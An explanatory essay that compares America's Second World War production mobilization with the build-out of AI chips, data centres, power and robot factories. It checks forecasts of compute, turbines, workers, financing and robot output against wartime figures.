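# The "arsenal of democracy" analogy for the AI and robot build-out

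## What the United States built between 1940 and 1945, and how long it took

Franklin Roosevelt called the United States the "arsenal of democracy" at the end of 1940, when he asked a country still at peace to make weapons for the nations fighting Germany, Italy and Japan. The phrase now usually means the whole American production effort of the Second World War, which made the United States the largest arms producer on either side. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed it to describe a build-out of computer chips, data centres, power plants to run them and, in time, factories that make robots in large numbers. People compare the two to learn how fast a rich country can raise its output of something it barely makes, once that becomes its top priority, and the war is the best-known example.

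In *Radio Address Delivered by President Roosevelt From Washington, December 29, 1940*, printed by the State Department, Roosevelt argued that if Britain fell, the Axis powers would turn on the Americas, and that the countries resisting them wanted planes, tanks, guns and freighters, not American soldiers. Makers of watches, cash registers and lawn mowers had already begun producing fuses, shells and pistols, but Roosevelt said that adding defence orders to existing factories would not be enough. He said the country had to build new plants and machines without worrying about having too many factories afterwards. Consumer goods would have to give way where they needed the same machines and raw materials as weapons.

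Mobilization, the redirection of a large part of a country's workers, factories and materials to one national purpose, had begun some months earlier. *The Emergence of National Income Accounting as a Tool of Economic Policy* (Fogel, Fogel and colleagues, 2013) dates the start to May 1940, when Roosevelt set up a National Defense Advisory Commission to organize industry. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, by the military historian Alan Gropman (1996), describes soldiers on manoeuvres in 1939 and 1940 who carried broomsticks for rifles and used trucks as pretend tanks. Chrysler, the first big tank manufacturer, received its first tank blueprints and its first order nine months after Germany invaded Poland. American tank production rose from 309 in 1940 to 29,500 in 1943, and aircraft production rose from 5,865 in 1939 to 96,379 in 1944.

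The build-up felt slow at the time. Congress passed Lend-Lease, which let the president send arms to allies who could not pay, in March 1941, and at the end of that year five million Americans still had no work. Spending on factory construction rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942, then began to fall after the third quarter of 1942. Arms output peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, a year or more after factory construction did. That gap gives some idea of the lead time, which is the delay between ordering something and having it in use. Arms output took about three and a half years to reach its peak from May 1940, or two years from the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

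The size of such an effort is usually measured by spending as a share of GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year. Christopher Tassava's overview of the war economy for EH.net gives this figure for each year. *Wartime Prosperity?*, by the economist Robert Higgs (1992), gives a measure that is in some ways more useful, the percentage of all workers, including soldiers, who had jobs in the armed forces or the defence industries.

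| Year | Defence spending, % of GDP (Tassava) | Defence employment, % of labour force (Higgs) | Aircraft output, 1939 = 100 (Tassava) | Munitions output, 1939 = 100 (Tassava) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 245 | 140 |
| 1941 | 5.1 | 8.5 | 630 | 423 |
| 1942 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 1,706 | 2,167 |
| 1943 | 32.2 | 39.4 | 2,842 | 3,803 |
| 1944 | 36.0 | 40.3 | 2,805 | 2,033 |
| 1945 | 37.2 | 39.2 | – | – |

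Tassava's percentages are rough. The spending figures come from federal budget tables, which run by fiscal year (ending in June at the time), and the GDP series used with them falls by 2% in 1943, when official statistics now show real growth of 17%. Elsewhere in the same article, Tassava gives 40% of gross national product (GNP, a measure close to GDP) for 1943, and Gropman gives 40% for 1944. The share rose from under 2% to a peak of about 36% to 40%, and the evidence doesn't allow a much more precise estimate.

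The labour figures do not depend on prices and give a similar result, but they include soldiers. In the last year of the war, the 12 million people in uniform made up about 18% of the labour force, so a little under half of the "defence" workers were not making anything. An estimate of the share of a nation's effort that can go into building things would therefore need to subtract them from the 40%.

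### Three growth rates that are easy to mix up

Between 1939 and 1944, according to Gropman, arms production rose from virtually nothing, industrial output tripled, and total output grew by 52%. These are very different speeds. One way to compare them is by doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at a steady rate of growth. If something grows by a factor F over n years, its doubling time is n × ln 2 ÷ ln F. Industrial output had a doubling time of about 3.2 years (5 × 0.693 ÷ 1.099), and total output had one of about 8.3 years (5 × 0.693 ÷ 0.419).

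The underlying index does not support the tripling, however. Gropman himself writes later in the same study that industrial production doubled. Another figure in circulation, a rise of "300%", would be a quadrupling. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production* series for manufacturing averages 7.26 in 1939 and 17.18 in 1944 (with 2017 as 100), an increase by a factor of 2.4. The factor is 2.6 from the weak spring of 1939 to the spring of 1944, the best quarter of the war, and it reaches 3 only when measured from the slump of spring 1938. The OECD's *Production, Sales, Work Started and Orders* series, which covers all industry except construction, gives a factor of 2.2.

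The 52% figure matches an old estimate, which Tassava repeats, that GNP rose from $88.6 billion to $135 billion in constant dollars. But the current official series, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product*, shows a rise of 92% over the same five years.

| Measure | Period | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions (Tassava) | 1939–43 | 38 | 9 months |
| Aircraft (Tassava) | 1939–43 | 28 | 10 months |
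| Manufacturing (Federal Reserve) | 1939–44 | 2.4 | 4.0 years |
| Industry except construction (OECD) | 1939–44 | 2.2 | 4.4 years |
| Total output, current series (Bureau of Economic Analysis) | 1939–44 | 1.9 | 5.3 years |
| Total output, older estimate (Gropman) | 1939–44 | 1.5 | 8.3 years |

Estimates of total US output during the war vary widely, largely because economists disagree about how to price weapons such as bombers. Higgs collects the competing estimates. With 1939 output set at 100, the official figure for 1944 was 172.5 in the 1975 statistics and 192.7 in the 1990 statistics. Simon Kuznets, the economist who had drawn up the government's first national income accounts, thought the official series allowed too little for wartime inflation and overpriced weapons. His revised figure, which also leaves out soldiers' pay and keep, is 135.8. Counting military spending only where it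 added to the stock of durable equipment and buildings gives 122.1, and excluding all military spending gives 105.4.

Higgs prefers the last of these because he sees defence as a cost of keeping a society going, not something people consume. He also has a more radical objection. The government fixed prices and told factories what to make, so wartime prices no longer measured what goods were worth to people, and adding up output at those prices produces a more or less arbitrary number. Civilians were also worse off than the official figures suggest. Using a price index that tries to correct for price controls, Higgs finds that consumption per head fell by more than 6% between 1941 and 1943, while people worked longer hours, moved into worse housing and stood in queues.

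This seems hard to answer as an argument about prosperity, but it matters less for the question of what a country can physically produce. Higgs denies that GNP measures even sheer production, but one can count weapons without using prices. He counts 86,338 tanks and 297,000 aircraft from mid-1940 to mid-1945, and calls the physical scale "awesome".

His non-military series also helps to show that nearly all of the increase in arms output came from redirecting production, with growth in total output adding a little. If the war share had stayed at 2% and only total output had grown, arms output would not quite have doubled in five years, even on the most generous official figure. Raising the share from under 2% to about 40% multiplied arms output by twenty or more.

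Non-military output rose by 19% from 1939 to 1941, even though rearmament was already under way. It then fell by 14% from 1941 to 1943, as the government expanded weapons production partly by diverting resources from civilian use.

### Where the extra output came from

The early years were easy because the Depression had left a great deal of slack, meaning idle workers and machines that a government can put to use without taking them from other work. By the official count, 8.1 million people were unemployed in 1940, or 14.6% of the civilian labour force, and 670,000 in 1944. (A count that treats people on government relief jobs as employed gives 9.5% for 1940.) Higgs points out that no economic theory is needed to explain this fall, because conscription accounts for it: the armed forces grew by almost 11 million over the same years. The factories had to recruit beyond the unemployed, and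 they hired women who had been at home, teenagers who left school and older people who came out of retirement.

Manufacturing employment rose from 10.2 million in 1939 to 16.6 million in 1944, and the average manufacturing week lengthened from 38.1 hours in 1940 to 45.2 in 1944. Together, these changes increased total factory hours by a factor of about 1.9, while factory output grew by a factor of 2.4. Output per hour therefore rose by roughly a fifth in five years, and most of the increase in output came from more people working longer hours.

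This fits Gropman's view that there was no production "miracle". The United States had raw materials, a big skilled workforce, good transport and two oceans protecting its factories from bombing, and he thinks the results were about what such a country should have managed. He points out that industrial output grew by 53% from 1921 to 1925 but by only 25% from 1941 to 1945. That comparison somewhat understates wartime growth, because 1921 was a deep slump, 1945 includes the months after the fighting stopped, and starting in 1941 leaves out a 51% rise in manufacturing over the previous two years. When Gropman compares 1941–44 with 1921–24 instead, wartime growth is slightly higher, at 45% to 38%. But his explanation of how such an ordinary rise in output could yield so many weapons is convincing. He attributes it to government money for new plants and to conversion, which means changing an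 existing factory or industry from one product to another.

The government had to pay because firms did not want to build. According to Fogel and colleagues, steel companies had run at 20% of capacity only a few years earlier, and they expected the Depression to return after the war and leave them with even more idle furnaces. Roosevelt's remark about people who feared surplus capacity applied to them. They turned down the government's first requests to expand, but it then offered better terms, and by Pearl Harbor steel capacity had grown by nearly 15%. The only American aluminium producer expanded greatly, and the government helped two more companies enter the business.

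According to Higgs, the government financed two-thirds of all investment in manufacturing plants and equipment from July 1940 to June 1945, and tax concessions and other subsidies induced most of the rest. The aircraft industry's floor space grew from 13 million square feet before the war to more than 167 million in 1943.

The government both paid for factories and bought what they made. Merchant shipbuilding shows how much this combination could achieve when it started early. The industry produced only 71 ships from 1930 to 1936. The Maritime Commission, a federal agency, then paid for shipyards and gave them contracts, and Tassava counts 106 ships from 1938 to 1940 and almost as many in 1941 alone. Henry Stimson, Roosevelt's secretary of war, thought that in a capitalist country "you've got to let business make money out of the process". After-tax corporate profits, adjusted for inflation,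 more than doubled by the height of the war.

Money could not resolve the competition for steel plate, which merchant ships, warships, tanks and new fuel refineries all needed at once. A single shipyard needed 763 kinds of it every month. One system for allocating materials failed, partly because the armed services objected to the role it gave the War Production Board, the civilian agency that ran war industry from January 1942. Late that year the Board introduced the Controlled Materials Plan, which concentrated on steel, copper and aluminium. Each claimant, such as the Navy or the Maritime Commission, converted its whole programme into tons of those metals, so that the Board could compare needs as different as tanks and destroyers. The Board added up the claims, cut them to fit the supply and gave each claimant an allotment to divide among its projects. For civilians, the Office of Price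 Administration capped prices and issued coupons for petrol, tyres, shoes, sugar and meat.

The government also banned the production of many consumer goods, including new cars, which freed metal and factories for the war. Executives had resisted converting their factories because they feared losing customers to competitors who did not convert, and the car companies did not switch fully to war work until 1942.

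Gropman is scathing about how long the organizing took. Roosevelt created the first agency to study mobilization in August 1939, but he didn't set up an office with real authority over all the others until May 1943. Gropman argues that with better management the country could have made more weapons sooner. If he is right, such an economy could have moved noticeably faster than the wartime record shows.

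### The feasibility dispute

American production had a limit, and in 1942 Kuznets and his former student Robert Nathan tried to calculate it. On 6 January Roosevelt had announced production targets of 60,000 planes, 45,000 tanks and 6 million tons of shipping for that year, and 125,000 planes, 75,000 tanks and 10 million tons for 1943. The War Production Board's Planning Committee, with Nathan as chairman and Kuznets as chief economist, had to judge whether the country could meet them.

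Nathan had made a version of this calculation in 1940, as Fogel and colleagues describe. One worker in seven was unemployed and many plants were running below capacity, so he first estimated what GNP would be at full employment. He then split that total between military and essential civilian uses, and estimated that the military would take 45%. Finally, his team calculated the level of GNP at which the country would run short of steel, aluminium or copper, since a shortage of one metal could stop the expansion well before the economy ran out of workers.

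The 1942 targets exceeded a ceiling of this kind. Kuznets argued in a secret memorandum that they were too high, and that setting an impossible target reduces output. Factories cannot expand production of every component at the same rate, so a country that chases an impossible total uses up its steel on tanks that have no treads and its aluminium on planes that have no propellers. An ambitious target that the country could reach would yield many more finished weapons.

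Senior officers disagreed, but the administration sided with the economists, and late in 1942 Donald Nelson, the Board's chairman, persuaded the services to scale back their demands. According to Tassava, Nelson made a slightly different argument, that all-out production in 1943 would damage the country's ability to keep producing afterward. According to *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001), the decision that followed the dispute was also key to how large the American forces became. The two questions were hard to separate because people who became soldiers could not work in the factories. Although the Planning Committee had won the dispute, its members resigned after a final meeting on 1 April 1943, the War Production Board's own record shows.

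The shipyards beat Roosevelt's original targets, but the tank and aircraft factories missed theirs. His targets for the two years added up to 120,000 tanks, and the country built about 88,000 in the entire war. Aircraft production peaked at 96,379 in 1944, well short of the 125,000 he wanted for 1943. These shortfalls are not a clean test of the economists' forecast, because the services had cut their orders by then, which also reduced output. Nathan's 45% is probably better evidence. He arrived at it before the United States entered the war, and the military's actual share at the peak was slightly lower.

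By early 1943 journalists were also writing about a limit to production. Time magazine reported that industrial production in January was 89% above its level before war broke out in 1939, and that production experts hoped for perhaps another 10% by midsummer, which would be about the limit. On the Federal Reserve's current index, manufacturing output rose 8% between the first and third quarters of 1943 and was up 16% by the spring of 1944, after which it fell.

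## How much compute a national effort could buy

To estimate how much AI hardware a country could acquire in a crash programme, writers usually start with the share of GDP that a past national effort used. They multiply that share by today's GDP and divide by the price of compute, the calculating capacity used to train and run AI models. Then they check whether anyone could supply the chips and the electricity, which is the hardest part.

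The answer also depends heavily on the precedent, because a "Manhattan Project for AI" would be much smaller than a wartime mobilization for AI. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year, and NASA's budget reached about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo programme. The Second World War effort as a whole peaked at 36% to 40%, which is 50 to 100 times as much.

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, uses the two small precedents, which come to $122 billion and $244 billion a year in today's economy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cites the same programmes in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* (June 2024), an essay in his *Situational Awareness* series. He puts both at 0.4% of GDP, probably because he counts only Apollo where Berg and Ho count all of NASA. He mentions them mainly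 to point out how small they were, and his own forecast soon grows so large that he compares it with railway booms and wartime borrowing.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast and the position in late 2026

Aschenbrenner starts from the cluster, or set of connected chips, on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. He estimates that it had the computing power of 10,000 H100s, the AI chip Nvidia released that year. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about tenfold every two years, and he extends that trend to 2030, assuming one kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent. He projects that total AI investment will grow more slowly, about doubling every year. The last column below treats $1 trillion as 3% of US GDP, as he does.

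| Year | Largest cluster, H100-equivalents | Power | Cost of cluster | World AI investment per year | Investment as % of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 0.1 GW | billions | $150 billion | 0.5 |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | tens of billions | $500 billion | 1.5 |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | hundreds of billions | $2 trillion | 6 |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | over $1 trillion | $8 trillion | 24 |

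A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The 100 GW cluster would use over 20% of the electricity the United States now generates, and all the world's AI chips in 2030 would use about as much as the country's entire output.

His closest peacetime precedent is the British railway boom, in which private investors spent about 40% of a year's GDP in total from 1841 to 1850, or 4% a year. The table's totals are for the whole world, which produces about $115 trillion a year. The $2 trillion in the 2028 row is under 2% of world output, while the $8 trillion in the 2030 row is about 7%, which exceeds the railway precedent. If Americans paid for everything, the 2028 row would exceed it too, and the 2030 row would fall between the 1942 and 1943 wartime levels as a share of the American economy.

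Two of his other comparisons are weaker than they look. China has invested more than 40% of its GDP each year for two decades, but that figure includes all its housing, roads and factories. The American government borrowed over 60% of GDP during the Second World War, equivalent to $17 trillion today, but it did so over about four years. That is about $4 trillion a year, half the AI investment he expects in 2030.

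AI spending has so far exceeded Aschenbrenner's forecast. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone plan capital expenditure of $720–740 billion for 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). Some of this money will go on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but probably not enough to bring the world total below the $500 billion Aschenbrenner forecast for that year. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, which is Aschenbrenner's figure for the whole world.

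He was also roughly right about revenue. He suggested that one big technology company might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July.

The clusters are harder to judge. In 2025, developers were building a 1.2 GW site for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, which is about the size he lists for 2026. For 2028 he needs 10 GW, but the two big projects that Berg and Ho discuss were planned at 3.4 GW (Abilene) and 4.5 GW (Homer City, Pennsylvania). His prices for the later years also look much too low. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a 1 GW campus costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. At that price, a 100 GW cluster would cost about $4 trillion.

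Other projections for the end of the decade are far below Aschenbrenner's. His path adds up to about $15.5 trillion from 2026 to 2030, while an IMF magazine article (2026) estimates that data centres worldwide may need $6.7 trillion in capital by 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh adds up planned American projects and gets $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, that would be larger than the American canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecoms booms, though slightly smaller than the British railway boom. Many of these projects have no funding yet. An October version of the paper lowers the total to nearly $9 trillion and the share to 3.2%, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026).

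So far the money has come out of other investment. US data centre investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT launched, but total private productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP, according to McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)*. The war economy also grew its arms output mostly by redirecting resources, though the government directed the shift.

### Epoch AI's estimate, factor by factor

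Berg and Ho ask a narrower question. Suppose the US government pooled the private sector's AI chips and spent at NASA's peak share of GDP for three years. How large a training run could it complete by the end of 2027? They measure the run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out, and calculate it like this:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 22 billion FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

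The 0.8 is the fraction of the money that goes on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with a dollar buying 30% more compute each year. An H100 delivers about 22 billion operations per second for each dollar of its price, and 8.64 million seconds is 100 days. The 0.4 is there because chips in a training run are waiting for data much of the time, so they do only about 40% of the arithmetic they could in theory. The final 2 is the speedup from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

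Berg and Ho also estimate the available compute from Nvidia's sales. American companies held about $99 billion worth of AI hardware in mid-2025, after depreciation, and on existing trends would add around $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027, that comes to about 27 million H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho convert this into 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but the utilization and number format in the formula above give about 1.8 × 10²⁹. This is close to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, which is 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3, the largest model at the time, and about 10,000 times that used for GPT-4.

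They think a national project would reach 500 times Grok 3's training compute about two years ahead of the trend. That seems about right, or slightly generous. Training compute had been growing fourfold a year, and at that rate a 500-fold increase takes about four and a half years. Grok 3 was released in early 2025, so the trend would reach that size in the middle of 2029.

Very little of the gain comes from extra money, because the $244 billion a year is about what American companies were already on course to spend. The government would add consolidation. Putting all the chips under one organization would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five, which by itself equals about a year of growth. The case for extra money at this scale has weakened further since then, because the four companies' spending in 2026 is about 2.3% of US GDP, nearly three times NASA's peak share.

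Berg and Ho calculate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, which is probably too low. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and cooling and other overheads add 10%. For 27 million chips, that makes 38 GW. Berg and Ho assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, which would reduce the total to about 18.5 GW. They then appear to have multiplied this by 0.4 for utilization to get 7.4 GW. But a chip that is waiting for data still draws a good deal of power, and a site needs enough supply for its peak load. The true figure is likely to be much nearer 18 GW than 7 GW. As a rough check, three years of spending at $244 billion a year would pay for about 18 GW of data centres at Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion per gigawatt.

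This matters for their conclusion that power would not limit the project for some time. They note that developers had newly planned 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity for 2027, which would cover 7.4 GW but less than half of 18.5 GW. Their fallback is to take electricity from plants near the Abilene or Homer City sites. They estimate that this would use about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's, and think residents would barely notice. The corrected figure raises those shares to about 10% and 29%, which residents would notice.

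### Turbines, chips and workers

Aschenbrenner expected power to be the tightest constraint, and his solution was natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania produce about 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough to generate almost 150 GW with simple generators or 250 GW with more efficient plants. He calculates that a 100 GW cluster would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 drilling rigs could complete in ten months. At his own conversion rate of 0.13 kilowatt-hours per cubic foot, it would take about 1,850 wells and 15 months. The difference hardly affects his argument, because gas is not the scarce input.

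Gas turbines are scarcer than the gas they burn. He allows $100 billion and about two years to build 100 GW of gas plants, and says that getting enough turbines would not be trivial. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Romeo Dean, reports that the three largest makers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Electric, expected to sell around 100 GW of gas turbines over five years. That is 20 GW a year for all customers worldwide, so one 100 GW cluster would take all five years of that output.

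At $41 billion per gigawatt, 20 GW of turbines a year can power about $820 billion of new data centres. That is roughly 2.5% of US GDP and close to what the big technology companies spend now. A government that spent 40% of GDP, the wartime share, would have nearly $13 trillion a year, enough in theory for over 300 GW of data centres annually. For comparison, the whole country generates an average of about 485 GW. Long before spending reached the wartime share, the government would have to put money into factories for turbines and transformers, and wait for them.

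Patel and Dean think that power sources other than gas turbines, such as solar panels, could physically meet even extreme demand, but a 1 GW data centre running on solar alone might need 20,000 acres and 30,000 people to install the panels. They also cite a Duke University study which found that the grid could carry another 76 GW if data centres agreed to cut their use for about 22 hours a year. That seems to me the cheapest option by far, though the extra capacity would be enough only until about 2028 if AI grows quickly.

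Lead times differ a lot between parts of the build-out. A data centre of a gigawatt or more takes about two years. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, when even 16 months would have been very fast for a similar project. Connecting a large new power source to the grid takes more than five years, so some companies generate electricity on site. Berg and Ho cite an earlier Epoch estimate of about five years for a power plant above 3 GW.

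Chips look easier, at least in raw manufacturing capacity. Aschenbrenner estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, could process about 400,000 advanced wafers a month in 2024, each yielding some 35 H100s. Epoch's 27 million H100-equivalents would therefore take about 16% of a year's output. He expected the shortages to be in high-bandwidth memory and in advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. But his 2030 row would require four times TSMC's entire advanced capacity, dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each, and perhaps over $1 trillion of investment once memory and packaging are included.

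Workers may be the hardest input to increase. The Abilene site employed over 5,000 people for 1.2 GW, so 100 GW would take about 417,000 at the same rate. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. Patel and Dean expect high pay to draw in enough people for a few years. The wartime factories added over six million workers, but many had been unemployed.

Supply already appears to limit spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering data centre capacity, and that Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

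Berg and Ho give several further reasons why their estimate may be too high. A government might only launch such a project during a crisis such as a war over Taiwan, which could cut off the chip supply. Developers also need time for experiments and smaller test runs before they can train a model hundreds of times larger than the last. A huge new buyer would also push up the price of compute, but their formula assumes the price falls every year. I think this last problem is the most general one with the share-of-GDP method, because when supply can't grow quickly, doubling the budget mostly raises prices.

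### Who pays

During World War II, manufacturers sold to a government that could not go bankrupt and that paid for most of their new factories. Today's build-out depends on companies' profits and, increasingly, on lenders. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, five companies (the four above and Oracle) will spend over $800 billion in 2026, exceeding their combined operating cash flow for the first time. For the four companies in Fitzgerald's figures, the cash left after capital expenditure fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion.

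*Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a shift towards debt and private credit, and warns that the boom can last only if AI firms meet high expectations for their earnings. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), the economists Wachter and Wachter argue that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending.

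Investors can withdraw their support quickly, which no arms manufacturer had to worry about in 1943. At the end of October 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent, reported that cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its earnings missed forecasts and its shares fell almost 13%, the worst day in its history. A week later technology shares in general had their worst day in a year. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) described worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

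The uncertainty also affects suppliers. Turbine makers expanded in the early 2000s because electricity demand seemed about to soar. It didn't, and the overcapacity nearly bankrupted them. They are as wary now as the steel companies were in 1940. Patel and Dean suggest that technology companies could solve this themselves by overpaying. Generation makes up only about 7% of a data centre's cost, so they could afford to pay $200 billion for turbines worth $100 billion. The extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of investment by the turbine makers at the current rate. Technology companies already make similar commitments on a very large scale. At the end of September, Alphabet had promised $924 billion in future purchases, though suppliers can rely on such a promise only if the company remains able to pay.

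Aschenbrenner expected the state to take over this role. In *The Project*, another essay in the series, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading AI labs will more or less voluntarily merge into a government effort, and that Congress will put trillions into chips and power. He also predicts that whoever runs the effort will have to put the economy on a "wartime footing" to make hundreds of millions of AI chips. As a precedent for the speed, he cites the spring of 2020, when Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks of the pandemic's arrival. That is good evidence that a legislature can find money quickly in a crisis. But much of the pandemic money replaced the lost income of households and firms, which didn't require building physical equipment such as turbines. As of December 2026, the labs remain separate private companies.

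The government's actions have been much more modest. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets it put its own orders ahead of everyone else's and fund production capacity. Berg and Ho would use the first power to move a national project to the front of the queue for turbines. In April 2026 President Trump instead used the funding power, in five determinations about energy. In one of them, published in the Federal Register (2026), he found that transformers, transmission lines, substations and other grid equipment were essential to national defence.

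These determinations let the Department of Energy offer purchase commitments and share costs with industry, as the law firm Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* explains. They don't require companies to do anything, according to the law firm Foley's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*. None of the five is about data centres themselves. The White House did not immediately confirm to Utility Dive how much money was available. Boudreau (2026) reports in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* that by October, as a Biden-era infrastructure grant ran out, the department had begun using Defense Production Act funds to get more out of the existing grid.

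## Whether car factories could be turned over to robots

The need for human workers limits the construction of data centres, turbines and power lines. Carl Shulman, a researcher then advising the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks advanced AI could remove this limit by converting the car industry to robot production, much as American factories converted to weapons production in the Second World War. He made the argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2023, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*.

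Shulman assumes that AI already does research and engineering better than people do, in enormous numbers of copies. Physical labour is then scarcer than thinking, because the world makes only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year and the better ones cost about $50,000. But billions of people could do far more physical work than they do now. Shulman guesses that physical motion is around 10% of the work people do, since even factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do. An untrained worker could wear a headset and carry a phone while an AI watched through the camera and explained each movement. Former office workers, guided this way, would build the first wave of robots.

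The factories would come from the car industry, which makes over 60 million cars a year and takes in more than $2 trillion. Shulman points out that American industry converted to war production within several years in the Second World War without a superhuman manager at every step. He says the car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year at its present size. If it grew tenfold, to about a third of today's economy, it could make ten billion a year, and human manual labor would soon matter much less.

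### Checking the billion

The estimate of a billion robots is based on weight. Sixty million cars at 1.5 tonnes each weigh 90 million tonnes, as much as a billion robots of 90 kg each. But a kilogram of robot costs more than a kilogram of car, and other ways of measuring the industry give much lower estimates.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, by Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI, estimates that a humanoid robot factory could make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, while car plants make about 0.1 cars. Based on floor space alone, the world's car factories would make slightly fewer robots than they now make cars. The paper also reports that a humanoid needs about six planetary reducers (precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement), and that the world makes about 3 million of them a year.

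| What stays at today's level | Assumption | Robots per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of output | 90 kg per robot | 1 billion |
| Car industry revenue | $5,000 per robot | 400 million |
| Car industry revenue | $20,000 per robot | 100 million |
| Car industry revenue | $50,000 per robot | 40 million |
| Car factory floor space | 0.09 robots per square foot | 54 million |
| Supply of planetary reducers | 6 per robot | 500,000 |

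The floor-space figure relies on one small American factory's target, which Denain and Rivière cut by 40% because it looked optimistic. A mature industry might do several times better. Still, tens of millions of robots a year looks more sensible for a straight conversion than a billion. Making a billion would require a price of $2,000 per robot and 2,000 times as many planetary reducers.

Shulman expects prices to fall a long way. Most wages in manufacturing pay for skill and education, which AI would supply almost free. Robot hands are expensive partly because companies make them in tiny batches, and they make so few because the software to control them isn't good enough. With better software, mass production and some design improvements, he thinks a $50,000 robot might cost $5,000.

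Benjamin Todd makes a similar calculation in *How quickly could robots scale up?* and also cites the wartime switch from cars to planes and tanks. He starts from 90 million cars a year and assumes that half their weight could become 80 kg robots, so production could reach roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. He also assumes that costs fall 20% each time production doubles, as they have for solar panels. Production would have to double nearly 17 times to grow from 10,000 robots a year at $100,000 each to a billion a year, and the price would then be about $2,500. (Todd gets about $2,000 by stopping after ten doublings and adjusting for the small amount of material in a robot.) But he notes that the cost decline per doubling ranges from 5% to 40% in other industries. At 10%, the price would be about $17,000, and a billion robots would cost about 15% of annual world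 output.

Expanding quickly raises the cost again. A company that uses a factory for ten years charges a tenth of the factory's price to each year's products. If the robot industry must double within one year, the price of that year's robots has to cover an entire second factory, so the capital part of their cost rises tenfold. If a $5,000 robot includes $1,000 for the factory, that $1,000 becomes $10,000 and the robot costs $14,000. If all $5,000 were capital cost, the price would be back at $50,000.

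Shulman thinks even this is affordable, because a robot working day and night could do a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of factory work a year. The robot would pay for itself in months, and the number of robots could also double in months. His comparison uses today's wages, which would fall as robots multiplied, so he treats it as a first step towards the physical question of how much robot work it takes to build another robot.

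### What the car makers did in the war

American car makers sold an average of 3.3 million cars a year between 1935 and 1941, then stopped making them for civilians in February 1942. Workers broke heavy machines out of their foundations with jackhammers and rebuilt the conveyors. Time reported that after six months at war, the industry had $14 billion of military orders, equal to three years of peacetime production. It had agreed to build 75% of the country's aircraft engines, 40% of its tanks and over a third of its machine guns. It ended up making about 56% of the country's aircraft engines.

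How much of the old equipment could be reused depended on the product. Geschelin (1942), in *CONVERSION for WAR*, described car plants that were switching to war work with virtually no new machine tools, and Hudson's engineers adapted many of their car-making machines to aircraft parts. But when Ford began making Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines at its Rouge plant, its existing tools covered only 10% of what it needed. Geschelin's figures help explain why. A connecting rod for an Allison aircraft engine took 93 operations, compared with 25 for a Cadillac's. According to Time, Chrysler's president said late in the war that before the company could build a car again, it would have to clear 17 million square feet of floor and set up at least 24,000 machine tools.

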